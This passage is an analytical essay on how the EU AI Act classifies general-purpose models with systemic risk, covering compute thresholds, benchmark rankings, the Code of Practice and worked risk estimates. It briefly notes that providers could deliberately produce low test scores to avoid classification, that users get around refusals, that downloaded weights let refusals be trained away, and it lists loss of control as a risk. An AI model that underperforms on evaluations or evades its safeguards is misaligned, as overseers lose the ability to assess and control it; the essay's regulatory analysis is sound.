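Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the thresholds and add tests through delegated acts, binding rules it adopts under powers the law gives it. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have done so, or to have designated a model.

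### Training compute

Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ("the Guidelines") provide for the two common ways to estimate this total.

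Training compute can be estimated from the model's design or from the hardware. For a typical language model, the design-based estimate is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 300 billion parameters and 12.8 trillion training tokens needs 6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (1.28 × 10¹³) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). The hardware-based estimate multiplies the number of chips by their average speed and the training time. For example, 10,000 chips that each average 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second reach the same total in about 67 days.

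The Commission prefers training compute because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily, even before training begins. The Commission concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but considers it the most suitable measure at present.

Hacker and colleagues point to research arguing that more efficient training and advances in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, have undermined the threshold. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. An ability that takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 5 × 10²⁴ in two years, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. But the largest training runs keep growing, so models that are no longer near the frontier stay above the threshold, which can make it too low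 to single out the most advanced models.

Critics also object that compute has little to do with how society uses a model. The presumption may not apply to a small model built into critical infrastructure, yet it covers a huge one that few people depend on.

These are good objections to using compute as a measure of risk, but weaker ones to using it as a first filter, because a provider can calculate compute from its own records, while forecasters differ 200-fold on the probability of an epidemic. A first filter still needs a sound second test for the models it misclassifies, and in the AI Act that test is a comparison with other models.

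### Which models are the "most advanced"?

Article 3(64) ties high-impact capabilities to the most advanced models, but does not specify how many models count as the most advanced or how close to the top model a model must be. The European Commission treats having high-impact capabilities as equivalent to being among the most advanced models, and expects the required level of capability to change over time.

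The classification is close to circular. A model is classified as having systemic risk because it is among the most advanced, and the Commission judges how advanced it is partly by its training compute, including how far it exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Compute therefore creates the presumption that a model belongs in the class and then counts as evidence when a provider disputes that presumption. Test results can provide evidence independent of compute, but someone still has to decide which score is high enough.

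Hacker and colleagues call a related difficulty the "moving target problem". Suppose a model leads the field in January and can help users plan cyberattacks. By December, several rivals are much better at it. The January model still has the same customers and could help the same attackers, but it may no longer count as having high-impact capabilities, because others have overtaken it. If progress slowed instead and a dozen models had similar scores, it would be unclear which were the most advanced.

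The fixed compute threshold probably keeps many ageing models in the class. The January model's training compute does not decrease, so the presumption still applies to it. Under the Guidelines, a provider presents its arguments against classification with its notification, and the Commission compares the model with others at that time. If the Commission has designated a model under Annex XIII, the provider may ask for a reassessment after six months, if it has new reasons, and again six months after a refusal. The Guidelines do not describe such a request for models classified through the presumption.

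According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. By then these models will be at least two years old and are unlikely to be among the most advanced, but the presumption will still cover any that exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Ranking models by their test results

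Another of the six studies for the Joint Research Centre tries to identify high-impact capabilities directly. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, combine the results of several existing tests into one score. Their worked example uses four tests and 33 models:

- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects;
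- GPQA-diamond, science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour;
- the hardest level of MATH, a set of mathematics problems;
- HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks.

The scores on these tests tend to rise and fall together, so a model that is good at mathematics is usually good at programming too. The researchers put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination accounting for as much of the variation between models as possible. They interpret this combination as general capability. It accounted for 69% of the variation, and the formula, with each test result written as a fraction between 0 and 1, is:

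Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The last step is to choose a reference model. As an illustration, Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose results of 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902 give it a score of about 0.99. Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o, scored at least that much. If they had chosen OpenAI's o1-preview, which scored 2.79, only two would have remained. The statistics rank the models but don't determine the cutoff, which the researchers leave to the enforcement authority, which would weigh law, policy and risk.

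One proposal is to save money by testing models in stages. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests, and similar cut-offs would apply to the science and mathematics questions. Only the remaining models would take the expensive tests, which require completing longer programming projects.

Hobbhahn and colleagues also recommend updating the tests and the reference score every six months, and they accept that some models would then drop out of the systemic-risk class. The threshold would keep moving under their method, but it would at least be public and change on dates that providers know in advance.

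The ranking was fairly stable. When the researchers removed any one of the four tests, the new ranking had a correlation above 0.9 with the original, where 1 means identical. But a small change in a test score could still change a model's classification. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o, and two more percentage points on GPQA-diamond would have added 0.065, enough to put it over the threshold.

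The example also shows that a model's score depends on how testers run the tests. DeepSeek-R1, then one of the strongest openly available models, came third from last because it repeatedly reached its text limit before answering. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge this error and describe the exercise as a proof of concept. A provider could deliberately produce such a result to avoid classification. The researchers propose that the regulator's result should take precedence if it gets substantially better performance by the same method. They expect most companies to avoid low scores anyway, because customers would see them.

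All 33 models are now far behind the frontier, but the method does not depend on them. Its more lasting limitation is that it measures only capability. The researchers leave open whether it is suitable for legal classification. A single score also leaves out nearly a third of the variation between models, which could include unusual strength in a dangerous subject.

### A provider with a model at 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

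Suppose a company settles its plan for the 67-day training run described above on 1 March and will start training on 1 April. The European Commission expects the company to estimate the compute before the run begins, because it has to reserve the chips in advance. Under Article 52(1), the company must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold. Its deadline is therefore 15 March, before the model exists.

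In its notification, the company must give the estimate to two significant figures, 2.3 × 10²⁵, and explain how it arrived at that number. According to the European Commission, the company files the notification through EU SEND, a secure platform for documents.

If the estimate had been below the threshold, the company would have had to keep counting training compute. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would exceed the threshold if later training added 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

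Article 52(2) lets the company argue in its notification that its model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The most promising argument is that the model will not be among the most advanced. The European Commission places the burden of proof on the company, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Since the company has not trained the model yet, it should submit forecasts of its test results, perhaps based on smaller models. The Commission also strongly advises the company to describe the model's design, data, training methods and expected use of tools.

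The Commission takes into account how far a model exceeds the compute threshold, and this one exceeds it by 130%, which could harm the company's case. But if rivals had already trained models with fifty times as much compute, the company could use the same figure to argue that its model was well behind them.

The Commission then accepts or rejects the arguments and gives reasons. Before rejecting them, it must send the company a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. The Guidelines set no deadline for the decision.

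In the meantime, the company's duties continue. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the extra duties apply from the moment the model met the condition for high-impact capabilities. The planned run would pass 10²⁵ FLOP on about day 29, so the duties would presumably begin then, more than a month before training ends. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end only when it informs the company, so the company may have paid for assessments it did not need.

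Keeping the duties in force during an objection is hard on a provider with a good case, but suspending them would be worse. Every provider would then have a reason to object, however weak its case. Companies replace their models so often that a few months' delay could cover the period when a model is most advanced and the assessment matters most.

Even after an acceptance, the company must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially, or if it learns that its information was substantially wrong or incomplete. The Commission can then reverse its decision, and it can also designate the model later under Annex XIII. If the company never notifies the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the company for the omission.

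### What "specific to" excludes

Once a model is in the class, its provider has to decide which of its risks are systemic. The answer depends partly on how the word "specific" in Article 3(65) is read, and Hacker and colleagues consider three readings. Two examples show how the readings differ: a new model that gives attackers much more help with cyberattacks than older models do, and a new model that discriminates against some job applicants just as older models do.

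| What must be specific to the most advanced models | Much more help with cyberattacks | The same bias in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| The category of risk | Excluded, because older models also give some help | Excluded |
| The level of risk | Included | Excluded |
| Nothing, as long as the capability behind the risk is present in them | Included | Included |

The results assume that the risk meets the other parts of the definition.

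Hacker and colleagues settle on the level of risk. They would have preferred the most inclusive reading, which requires only that the capability be present, but they find three obstacles. Article 51 links high-impact capabilities to test results and to very large amounts of compute, which would make little sense if ordinary text generation counted. The Guidelines assume that these capabilities distinguish the most advanced models from the rest. The Code of Practice's list of capabilities that can cause systemic risk includes narrower ones, such as offensive cyber skills.

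The argument from Article 51 is the strongest, because the Guidelines and the Code are not binding. Ordinary usage also supports it, since people would not normally call a problem "specific to" new cars if old cars had it too.

Hacker and colleagues criticise the Act for leaving out dangers that old and new models share. One of their examples of serious harm from less advanced models is image generators that produce fake nude pictures of real people. They argue that a lawmaker may have good reasons, such as sparing small companies, to limit heavy duties to a few models, but should not imply that other models cannot cause systemic risk.

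Comparing levels also requires a baseline. Almost any current model is far more dangerous than one from 2020, but may be only slightly more so than a rival released last month. If each of ten successive models increased a risk by 10%, none would be much worse than its predecessor, but the tenth would carry about 2.6 times the original risk. Neither the Act nor Hacker and colleagues specify which older model a provider should compare against.

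### Do safeguards count?

Hacker and colleagues argue that even one of the most advanced models might not belong in the class if it refuses dangerous requests almost without fail. In their view, a model must have high-impact capabilities and also present systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. They reason that if capabilities alone were enough, a model with "near-perfect guardrails" would count as systemically risky even if it could not really cause systemic harm.

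The European Commission accepts that a model with high-impact capabilities might, in an exceptional case, present no systemic risk. But when classifying a model, it refuses to consider safeguards that the provider has added or plans to add. In its view, a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks, and the safeguards count only as part of the provider's duty to reduce them.

Risk managers would describe this as a dispute between inherent risk, which exists before any precautions, and residual risk, which remains after them. The Act's text partly supports Hacker and colleagues. Article 52(2) refers to a model's "specific characteristics", which arguably include a trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests. They also read "specific" as comparing levels of risk, and a well-protected new model might be less dangerous than an unprotected old one.

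The Commission has the better practical argument. If good safeguards took a model out of the systemic-risk class, the provider would no longer have a duty under Article 55 to check that they still worked. Users keep finding ways around refusals, and anyone who can download a model's parameters may be able to train the refusals away. A chemical plant with reliable valves is still a hazardous site, since inspections are one reason the valves stay reliable.

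The Commission's position leaves little room for the exception in Article 52(2). A provider whose model has high-impact capabilities would have to show that something other than safeguards makes it harmless. The provider might argue, for example, that the model is outstanding at mathematics but knows almost nothing about biology, computer security or persuasion. The Guidelines give no example of a case that would succeed. Only the Court of Justice could settle whether the Commission has read that provision correctly.

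### Testing for dangerous behaviour

In a separate study for the Joint Research Centre, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) looks for a measure that is closer to risk than capability is. He argues that high capability is not the same as high risk, and that a model below the frontier may still be able to help with an attack and do so when asked. Safety benchmarks test for this directly, for example by counting how often a model complies with dangerous requests.

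Vanschoren proposes a "dual-trigger" system that considers both a model's general capabilities and its harmful tendencies. All general-purpose models would first take inexpensive capability tests and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models that exceeded a capability threshold, showed a warning sign or were meant for a sensitive field such as medical diagnosis would then undergo more thorough tests for specific dangers.

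Vanschoren considers the available tests for cybersecurity fairly mature, but describes those for harmful manipulation and loss of control as at an early stage. A survey he cites covers 144 sets of safety tests, many of them limited to very specific problems. Some consist of AI-written questions, which can be unreliable. Many models failed more than 10% of the time on AI Luminate, a set of tests for 12 kinds of hazard. Vanschoren also warns that fixed tests miss unforeseen dangers and that expert attackers may get around them, so human testers still have to try to break each model.

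A failure rate on such a test is the probability of a harmful answer, not the probability of harm that Article 3(2) requires. A model that complies with one dangerous request in a thousand may cause much more harm than one that complies with one in ten but gives useless answers.

It is also legally unclear whether one trigger would be enough or both would be necessary. If one were enough, the system would cover weaker models with dangerous tendencies, which seems to be Vanschoren's aim. But Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, so a bad safety score alone might not be a valid ground for classification. If both were necessary, an advanced model trained to refuse dangerous requests would pass the safety tests and no longer be classified, which the Commission's position on safeguards rules out. Safety tests therefore fit more easily into the risk assessment under Article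 55 than into the decision about which models must undergo that assessment.

### A dangerous model that may not be "general-purpose"

Both routes in Article 51 apply only to general-purpose AI models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that may not qualify as one. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, works with proteins instead of human language. A scientist can give it part of a protein's sequence, its three-dimensional shape or a description of its function, and the model fills in the rest. This could speed up the design of medicines and vaccines, but perhaps also of biological weapons. Anyone can download the smallest version, while the two larger ones are available only through a service with safety filters.

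Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. Help with several steps can matter even if no single step becomes easy. If an attacker has a 50% chance of completing each step, the chance of completing all seven is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%. If a tool raises the chance to 75% for four of the steps, the overall chance rises to about 4%.

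The danger is plausible but unproven. Qureshi and colleagues describe their ratings as subjective and did not test whether ESM3 helps anyone in a laboratory. They also cite researchers who think current biological models are unlikely to increase the real risk.

Whether ESM3 is general-purpose depends on what "significant generality" means in Article 3(63). It performs many tasks, but all of them concern proteins. The European Commission's rule of thumb is that a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. ESM3 does not generate human language. One of the Guidelines' examples of models outside the definition is those trained specifically for "physical systems", if they can do only a narrow set of tasks.

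Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not currently regulate ESM3 in a meaningful way. They also note that Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, which suggests that the drafters had biological dangers in mind. But this mention does not show that a model limited to proteins is general-purpose, because a chatbot that can also read DNA would fit the same entry.

Their case also has a numerical problem. They give the training compute of the smallest version as 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well above the Commission's threshold of 10²³. But they report that this version has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion tokens, for which the usual formula gives 6 × (1.4 × 10⁹) × (7.71 × 10¹¹) ≈ 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The higher figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. If so, the smallest version, which anyone can download, meets neither the compute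 criterion nor the language one.

Neither criterion is decisive, however, because the Guidelines accept that a model meeting neither may still be general-purpose in exceptional cases. The Commission could therefore treat ESM3 as general-purpose and then designate it under Article 51(1)(b), which Qureshi and colleagues consider the easiest short-term remedy. They would prefer the Commission to revise the Guidelines as well, for instance by dropping the language criterion or recognising generality within one field. Both steps are possible without new legislation, but their more thorough proposal, to let the Commission designate a dangerous model even if it is not general-purpose, would require amending the Act.

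## What guidance can a provider rely on to identify and judge the risks?

Article 55 requires providers of models classified as having systemic risk to assess and mitigate those risks, but gives no method. The most detailed instructions are in the Safety and Security chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice. The Commission could still find that a provider following the chapter had broken the law.

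### The legal force of each source

The table lists the sources from the strongest to the weakest.

| Source | Legal force | Help with assessing systemic risks |
|---|---|---|
| Articles of the Act | Binding | State the duty and the definitions |
| Harmonised standards | Voluntary, but compliance creates a presumption of conformity | None appears to exist for Article 55 |
| The Code | Voluntary, but a provider may rely on it to demonstrate compliance | A full method |
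| The Guidelines | Not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them | Little, because they mainly cover which models and companies have duties |
| Statements by the AI Office or the scientific panel | Not binding | Information that signatories of the Code have agreed to consider |

Only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission acknowledges. The Court does not appear to have ruled yet on the meaning of systemic risk.

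A harmonised standard would give providers more protection than the Code does, but one is unlikely soon. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have asked the European standards bodies to write one for Article 55. The 2026 omnibus requires the Commission to request certain standards "without undue delay", but this requirement concerns high-risk AI systems.

The Code and the Guidelines are harder to rank than the table suggests. Article 55(2) mentions codes of practice but not guidelines, which puts the Code higher. But in recital (i) of the chapter, signatories accept that they must interpret it in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act. If the two conflicted, a signatory would probably have to follow the Guidelines.

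Informal statements can also matter more than their legal status implies. When looking for risks, signatories must take into account relevant information from the AI Office, the scientific panel and other initiatives the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose. If the AI Office warned that new models were making a certain kind of bank fraud much easier, the warning would not be legally binding, but a signatory that ignored it would break its commitment.

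### What following the Code proves

Article 55(2), as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 55.2*, lets providers "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance. Only harmonised standards create a presumption of conformity, although Hacker and colleagues write of one for providers that follow the Code.

The Commission appointed nine independent experts, including Samwald and Bengio, to lead the drafting of the chapter. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, they write that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they describe the chapter as specifying "a way of complying" with some of the Act's duties, which leaves room for other ways.

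The difference between evidence and a presumption would matter if a provider followed every step and the Commission later concluded that it had overlooked a systemic risk. Under a presumption, the Commission would have to show why the provider had still fallen short. Without one, the provider has to make its own case, using its adherence to the Code as evidence.

That evidence would be fairly strong. In August 2025 the Commission concluded that the Code meets the Act's adequacy requirements and contributes to its proper application, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Commission would find it awkward to fine a company for doing what it had endorsed. A dispute over whether the company followed the Code is more likely, because many of the measures require only "appropriate" steps. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, so people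 can disagree about which steps qualify in a given case.

Signing also has practical advantages. On its web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Under the Guidelines, the Commission will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, and it may take those commitments into account when it sets a fine.

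Article 55(2) requires providers to show other means of compliance if they neither adhere to an "approved" code nor comply with a standard. The 2026 omnibus amendments kept the word "approved" but abolished the formal approval procedure in the old Article 56(6), which is still on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Read literally, the amended text means that the Commission can no longer approve any code, so every signatory would have to justify its methods as if it had never signed.

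This reading would defeat the purpose of the article's first sentence, which lets providers rely on codes and does not mention approval. It would also contradict recital 117, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, which calls codes "a central tool" for compliance. The sensible interpretation is that a favourable assessment counts as approval. The European Commission evidently agrees, since it tells providers on its page that they can show compliance by adhering to the Code.

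### What a provider that has not signed must show

A provider that has not signed the Code has the same duties under Article 55. It must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Act does not define. The Guidelines suggest a gap analysis, in which the provider compares its measures with the Code's and explains how its own meet the Act's requirements. They also warn that such a provider may receive more requests for information.

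At a minimum, the provider would need to explain how it searched for systemic risks, how it tested the model, why it considered the remaining risks acceptable and what it did about the others. It could use a very different method from the Code's, such as having an outside body carry out the whole assessment. But it would then have to persuade the Commission that the method was adequate, while a signatory can point to one that the Commission has already assessed.

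Companies that reject the Code are therefore still likely to be measured against it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the safety chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models. A company that rejects only part of the Code can also be measured against that part. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

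### How signatories identify systemic risks

Samwald and colleagues give signatories two ways of finding systemic risks, both in Measure 2.1. Every signatory must include four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where a model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making such weapons much easier to obtain;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
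- cyber offence, where a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by making them possible for less skilled attackers;
- harmful manipulation, where a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The signatory must also search for other risks. It starts from the five types of risk taken from Article 3(65) and the Code's examples, and lists the risks that could come from its model and might be systemic. It must consider general research, what it knows about its own and similar models, and past incidents, including near misses, where a serious incident could have happened but did not.

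The signatory then examines the nature of each candidate. Besides the three essential characteristics, which repeat the Act's definition, six contributing characteristics count towards treating a risk as systemic:

- it grows with the model's capabilities;
- it grows with the model's reach;
- it can materialise faster than people can respond;
- it can set off other systemic risks or chain reactions;
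- its effects are difficult or impossible to reverse;
- a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

The Code does not specify how many of these six a risk needs. In principle, a risk with none of them could still be systemic if it had all three essential characteristics.

Finally, the signatory looks at where the risk comes from. Appendix 1.3 lists 37 possible sources. Fourteen are capabilities, such as long-term planning, and ten are propensities, meaning tendencies in the model's behaviour, such as discriminatory bias. The other 13 concern the model's properties and circumstances, such as its access to tools, its number of users and how easily someone could remove its safeguards. The list helps the signatory think of possible risks, but it does little to separate systemic risks from ordinary ones, because almost every advanced model can use tools and sometimes invents facts.

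### How recital (i) brings in probability

None of the nine characteristics requires the harm to be likely. But under Recital (i), when there is doubt about Appendix 1, signatories must interpret it in good faith using two definitions, even though they fit together badly. Article 3(2) defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and Article 3(65) defines systemic risk.

This makes probability relevant when a provider first decides which risks to include in the assessment. The provider can leave out a far-fetched scenario in which a translation error starts a war, even though the damage would be enormous. But it should hesitate to leave out a serious harm that is almost certain to occur just because that harm doesn't fit neatly into the appendix.

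The recital applies only in cases of doubt, and Measure 2.1 clearly requires providers to include all four specified risks. A provider therefore cannot use the recital to drop one of them by arguing that the harm is unlikely. A provider also cannot treat a lack of data as proof that a risk is small, because Recital (g) gives the precautionary principle an important role where the science does not yet allow a complete assessment.

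Recital (i) also sets no minimum probability and gives no guidance for cases where the two definitions conflict, as they may when a harm is very likely but hardly affects the market. Because it is a recital in a voluntary document, it has limited legal weight and cannot settle what the Act means for providers that have not signed.

### The dispute over fundamental rights

The list of specified risks shrank from six to four during drafting. The first draft, published in November 2024, included versions of the present four, as well as large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research. By the third draft, in March 2025, only four were left. The final text still mentions automated AI research as a possible cause of loss of control, but discrimination has no similar place among the specified risks.

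The third draft put risks to fundamental rights on a second list, which providers had to consider only when deciding whether to add further risks. Civil-society groups and members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act argued that this made optional something the Act requires, since Article 3(65) names fundamental rights alongside public health and safety.

In a note in the Code's second draft, the AI Office pointed out that the Act already defines systemic risk and suggested that guidance on the term might belong in its own guidelines rather than in the Code. But the Guidelines of July 2025 mostly deal with other questions, so the Code's appendix remains the main guidance on which risks count as systemic.

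The final Code kept the list of four risks but strengthened the requirement to search for others. Every signatory must start that search from five types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, and must draw on examples that include discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression. Defenders of the text can therefore reply that Measure 2.1(1) still requires providers to consider rights. Leading members of Parliament welcomed the result as a compromise that preserved the core protections.

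The reply is correct, but considering a risk is a weaker duty than assessing it in full. A provider must analyse cyber offence whatever it thinks of the Act's definition. It can drop discrimination if it concludes that the bias is no worse than in older models, or that it has no significant impact on the market. These parts of the definition are the hardest for risks to fundamental rights to meet. The critics were therefore right that leaving discrimination off the list has practical consequences, but the final Code does not make fundamental rights optional.

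Samwald and colleagues base the four specified risks on the types, nature and sources of risk in the appendix, and on international approaches. They do not explain in the chapter why they left out discrimination. One plausible reason is that weaker models discriminate too, which makes the risk hard to describe as specific to high-impact capabilities.

### Estimating a risk and deciding whether to accept it

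For each risk on its final list, the signatory writes scenarios describing how the harm might come about. Under Measure 2.2, the signatory decides how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them. It then gathers information, tests the model and traces the steps that could lead from the model to the harm.

Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of both probability and severity, but not necessarily in figures. A company can give a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros. It can also describe the harm as "unlikely" with a "high" impact, or combine the two into a single rating such as "moderate". This flexibility is reasonable when well-informed forecasters disagree 200-fold. But the same word can stand for very different estimates, so the AI Office would have to read the analysis behind it. Signatories must describe that analysis in a report on the model before they release the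 model.

The company also has to decide which risks are acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, it normally defines risk tiers in advance. These must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be a tier that the model has not yet reached. The company describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far.

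A company can define the tiers by capabilities alone, and adding risk estimates to them is optional. It still has to consider its estimate of probability and severity in the final decision, but the Code does not specify how much weight to give that estimate. A company could therefore estimate a probability, record it, and then decide almost entirely based on a capability test.

For risks other than the four specified ones, a company may use different acceptance criteria if tiers are unsuitable. These criteria only have to be "appropriate". They do not have to meet the requirements that tiers be measurable and include a level not yet reached.

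Both approaches require a safety margin that allows for tests that underestimate the model, improvements in the model after the assessment, and safeguards that people get around. The Code does not specify how large the margin should be.

The company must also decide whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable, which means considering very different dangers together, such as cyberattacks and epidemics. The Code gives no method for combining them. If any single risk or the overall risk is unacceptable, the company may not proceed until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment. It may have to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

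### A specified risk: cyber offence

Suppose a company's new model is clearly better than its previous one at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Because cyber offence is a specified risk, the company can go straight to scenarios without deciding whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities or affects the Union market.

The company might choose a scenario in which criminals use the model to break into hospital networks and demand a ransom, and another in which a beginner uses it to attack a water company. It has to decide whether these are enough. If it left out attacks that the model carries out largely by itself, the AI Office could reasonably ask why.

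Next, the company tests the model. Appendix 3 requires the testers to get at least as much out of the model as the relevant attackers could, so a test in which the model refuses every request is not enough if attackers could get around the refusals. Under the Code, the testers should have access to a version with as few safeguards as possible, and at least 20 working days is appropriate for most tests. Independent outside experts normally have to test the model too. The company could skip the outside testing if the model were "similarly safe or safer" than one it had already assessed, but that requires scores at most negligibly higher than the older model's, and this model's scores are clearly higher.

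The company can then estimate the harm. Suppose, for the hospital scenario, that 40 criminal groups each make five attempts a year, and that a successful attack costs €3 million on average. The company thinks the model would raise the success rate from 2% to 5%:

- without the model: 40 × 5 × 0.02 × €3 million = €12 million a year;
- with the model: 40 × 5 × 0.05 × €3 million = €30 million a year.

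The model adds €18 million to the expected harm. If the company thinks the success rate could be anywhere from 3% to 10%, the model adds between €6 million and €48 million. The Code allows the company to report these figures or to describe the probability as "likely" and the impact as "high".

To decide whether the risk is acceptable, the company needs tiers. Because cyber offence is a specified risk, it cannot use other criteria instead. It might define them by what the model can do with little human help:

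1. exploit known flaws in poorly protected computers;
2. break into at least 10 of 20 practice networks that resemble those of a medium-sized organisation;
3. find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected critical infrastructure.

The model breaks into nine of the 20 networks, one fewer than the second tier requires. But the company has set a safety margin of two networks, because its testers may have missed something and attackers will have more time. It therefore applies the second tier from eight networks and has to introduce the safeguards planned for that tier, such as monitoring requests and limiting the strongest cyber functions to customers whose identity it has checked. With no margin, it could have released the same model without these safeguards.

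Suppose the company expects these safeguards to prevent two thirds of the additional harm, reducing it from €18 million to €6 million a year. The report to the AI Office must compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities, so the AI Office can see how much the company's conclusion depends on the safeguards working. Neither the Act nor the Code gives a figure to compare with the remaining €6 million. The company has to explain why that amount is acceptable.

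### An unspecified risk: false medical advice

Suppose people in the EU have ten million conversations a month with an assistant about their health. One answer in 1,000 contains a dangerous mistake, such as a wrong dose, and one in 100 people who receive such an answer acts on it and is harmed. That is 10,000,000 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 100 = 100 people harmed a month, or 1,200 a year. If each rate could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, the yearly total could be between about 130 and 10,800.

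False medical advice is not a specified risk, but it clearly belongs on the list of candidates because it threatens public health and false content is among the examples in Appendix 1.1. The appendix also lists a tendency to invent facts, unreliable performance and the number of users as sources of risk. The company then has to compare the risk with the nine characteristics.

| Characteristic | Does false medical advice have it? |
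|---|---|
| Specific to high-impact capabilities (essential) | Disputed, because older models make such mistakes too |
| Significant impact on the Union market (essential) | Disputed, and dependent on the meaning of "market" |
| Impact can spread across the value chain (essential) | Yes, if pharmacies, insurers or health apps also use the model |
| Grows with capabilities | Unclear, because better models make fewer mistakes but people may trust them more |
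| Grows with reach | Yes |
| Can outpace the response | Possibly, if an update introduces a new mistake |
| Can set off other risks | Possibly, for example if false advice about vaccines contributes to an outbreak |
| Hard to reverse | Yes for the people harmed, though the company can correct the model |
| A few people or events can do disproportionate harm | Generally no, although one faulty update could affect many users |

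The comparison with older models is the most difficult. Suppose the company's previous model made dangerous mistakes in one of every 500 answers, twice the new model's rate, but users were more sceptical, and only one in 400 of those who received such an answer came to harm. With the same number of conversations, the older model would have harmed 50 people a month. The new model harms twice as many people, even though it makes half as many mistakes, because its answers are more convincing.

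On the reading Hacker and colleagues defend, this increase could make the risk specific to high-impact capabilities. The company might reply that people trust the new model because AI has become familiar, not because of the model's capabilities. It could test this by showing volunteers answers from both models, without saying which model produced each, and checking which answers they were more willing to follow.

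The company's judgment also depends on how it reads "Union market". If treating each injured person costs €5,000, the total is €6 million a year, which is tiny compared with the EU economy. The company could easily conclude that the impact is not significant if it reads the term economically. On the broad reading, it would have to decide whether 1,200 injuries a year are significant in a population of about 450 million.

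Recital (i) exists for doubts like these. Under Article 3(2), there is a good case for including the risk, because the harm is practically certain and sometimes fatal. But the recital also refers the company back to Article 3(65), where the doubts about capabilities and the market arose. The recital therefore makes the risk harder to dismiss but doesn't resolve those doubts. With these figures, it is probably better to include the risk, since the new model has doubled a serious harm to public health. A company that used the economic reading could still leave it out in good faith, but it would have to describe in its report how it searched for such risks, and the AI Office could disagree with the result.

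If the company includes the risk, capability tiers would be a poor way to judge it. A model that knows more medicine may be safer, so a tier based on medical knowledge could require stricter safeguards even as the danger falls. The company may therefore use another criterion, such as a dangerous mistake in no more than one of every 2,000 answers to ordinary health questions.

Checking this takes a lot of testing. If doctors reviewed 2,000 answers and found no dangerous mistakes, the true rate could still easily be above one in 2,000. They would need to find none in about 6,000 answers to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 2,000. Real patients may also describe their symptoms less clearly than the test questions do, so the company might add a safety margin and aim for one in 4,000, which would require about 12,000 answers without a dangerous mistake.

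If the rate were one in 2,000, and the number of conversations and the level of trust stayed the same, the assistant would still harm 600 people a year. The company would have to justify that number too, perhaps by comparing it with the harm people would suffer if they used an ordinary web search or sought no advice. After release, it must keep monitoring the model, for example through user complaints and incident reports, and reconsider its decision if the harm is greater than it estimated.

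## How have providers and the AI Office applied the definition?

Providers describe the results of their risk assessments under the Code in a model report to the AI Office. The public usually sees only a summary or whatever the company chooses to publish. Public evidence of how companies and officials apply Article 3(65) therefore comes from the list of signatories, the companies' published safety frameworks, accounts of the AI Office's questions, and a few incidents. None of these shows in full how a company decided whether a particular risk was systemic.

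### Who signed the Code

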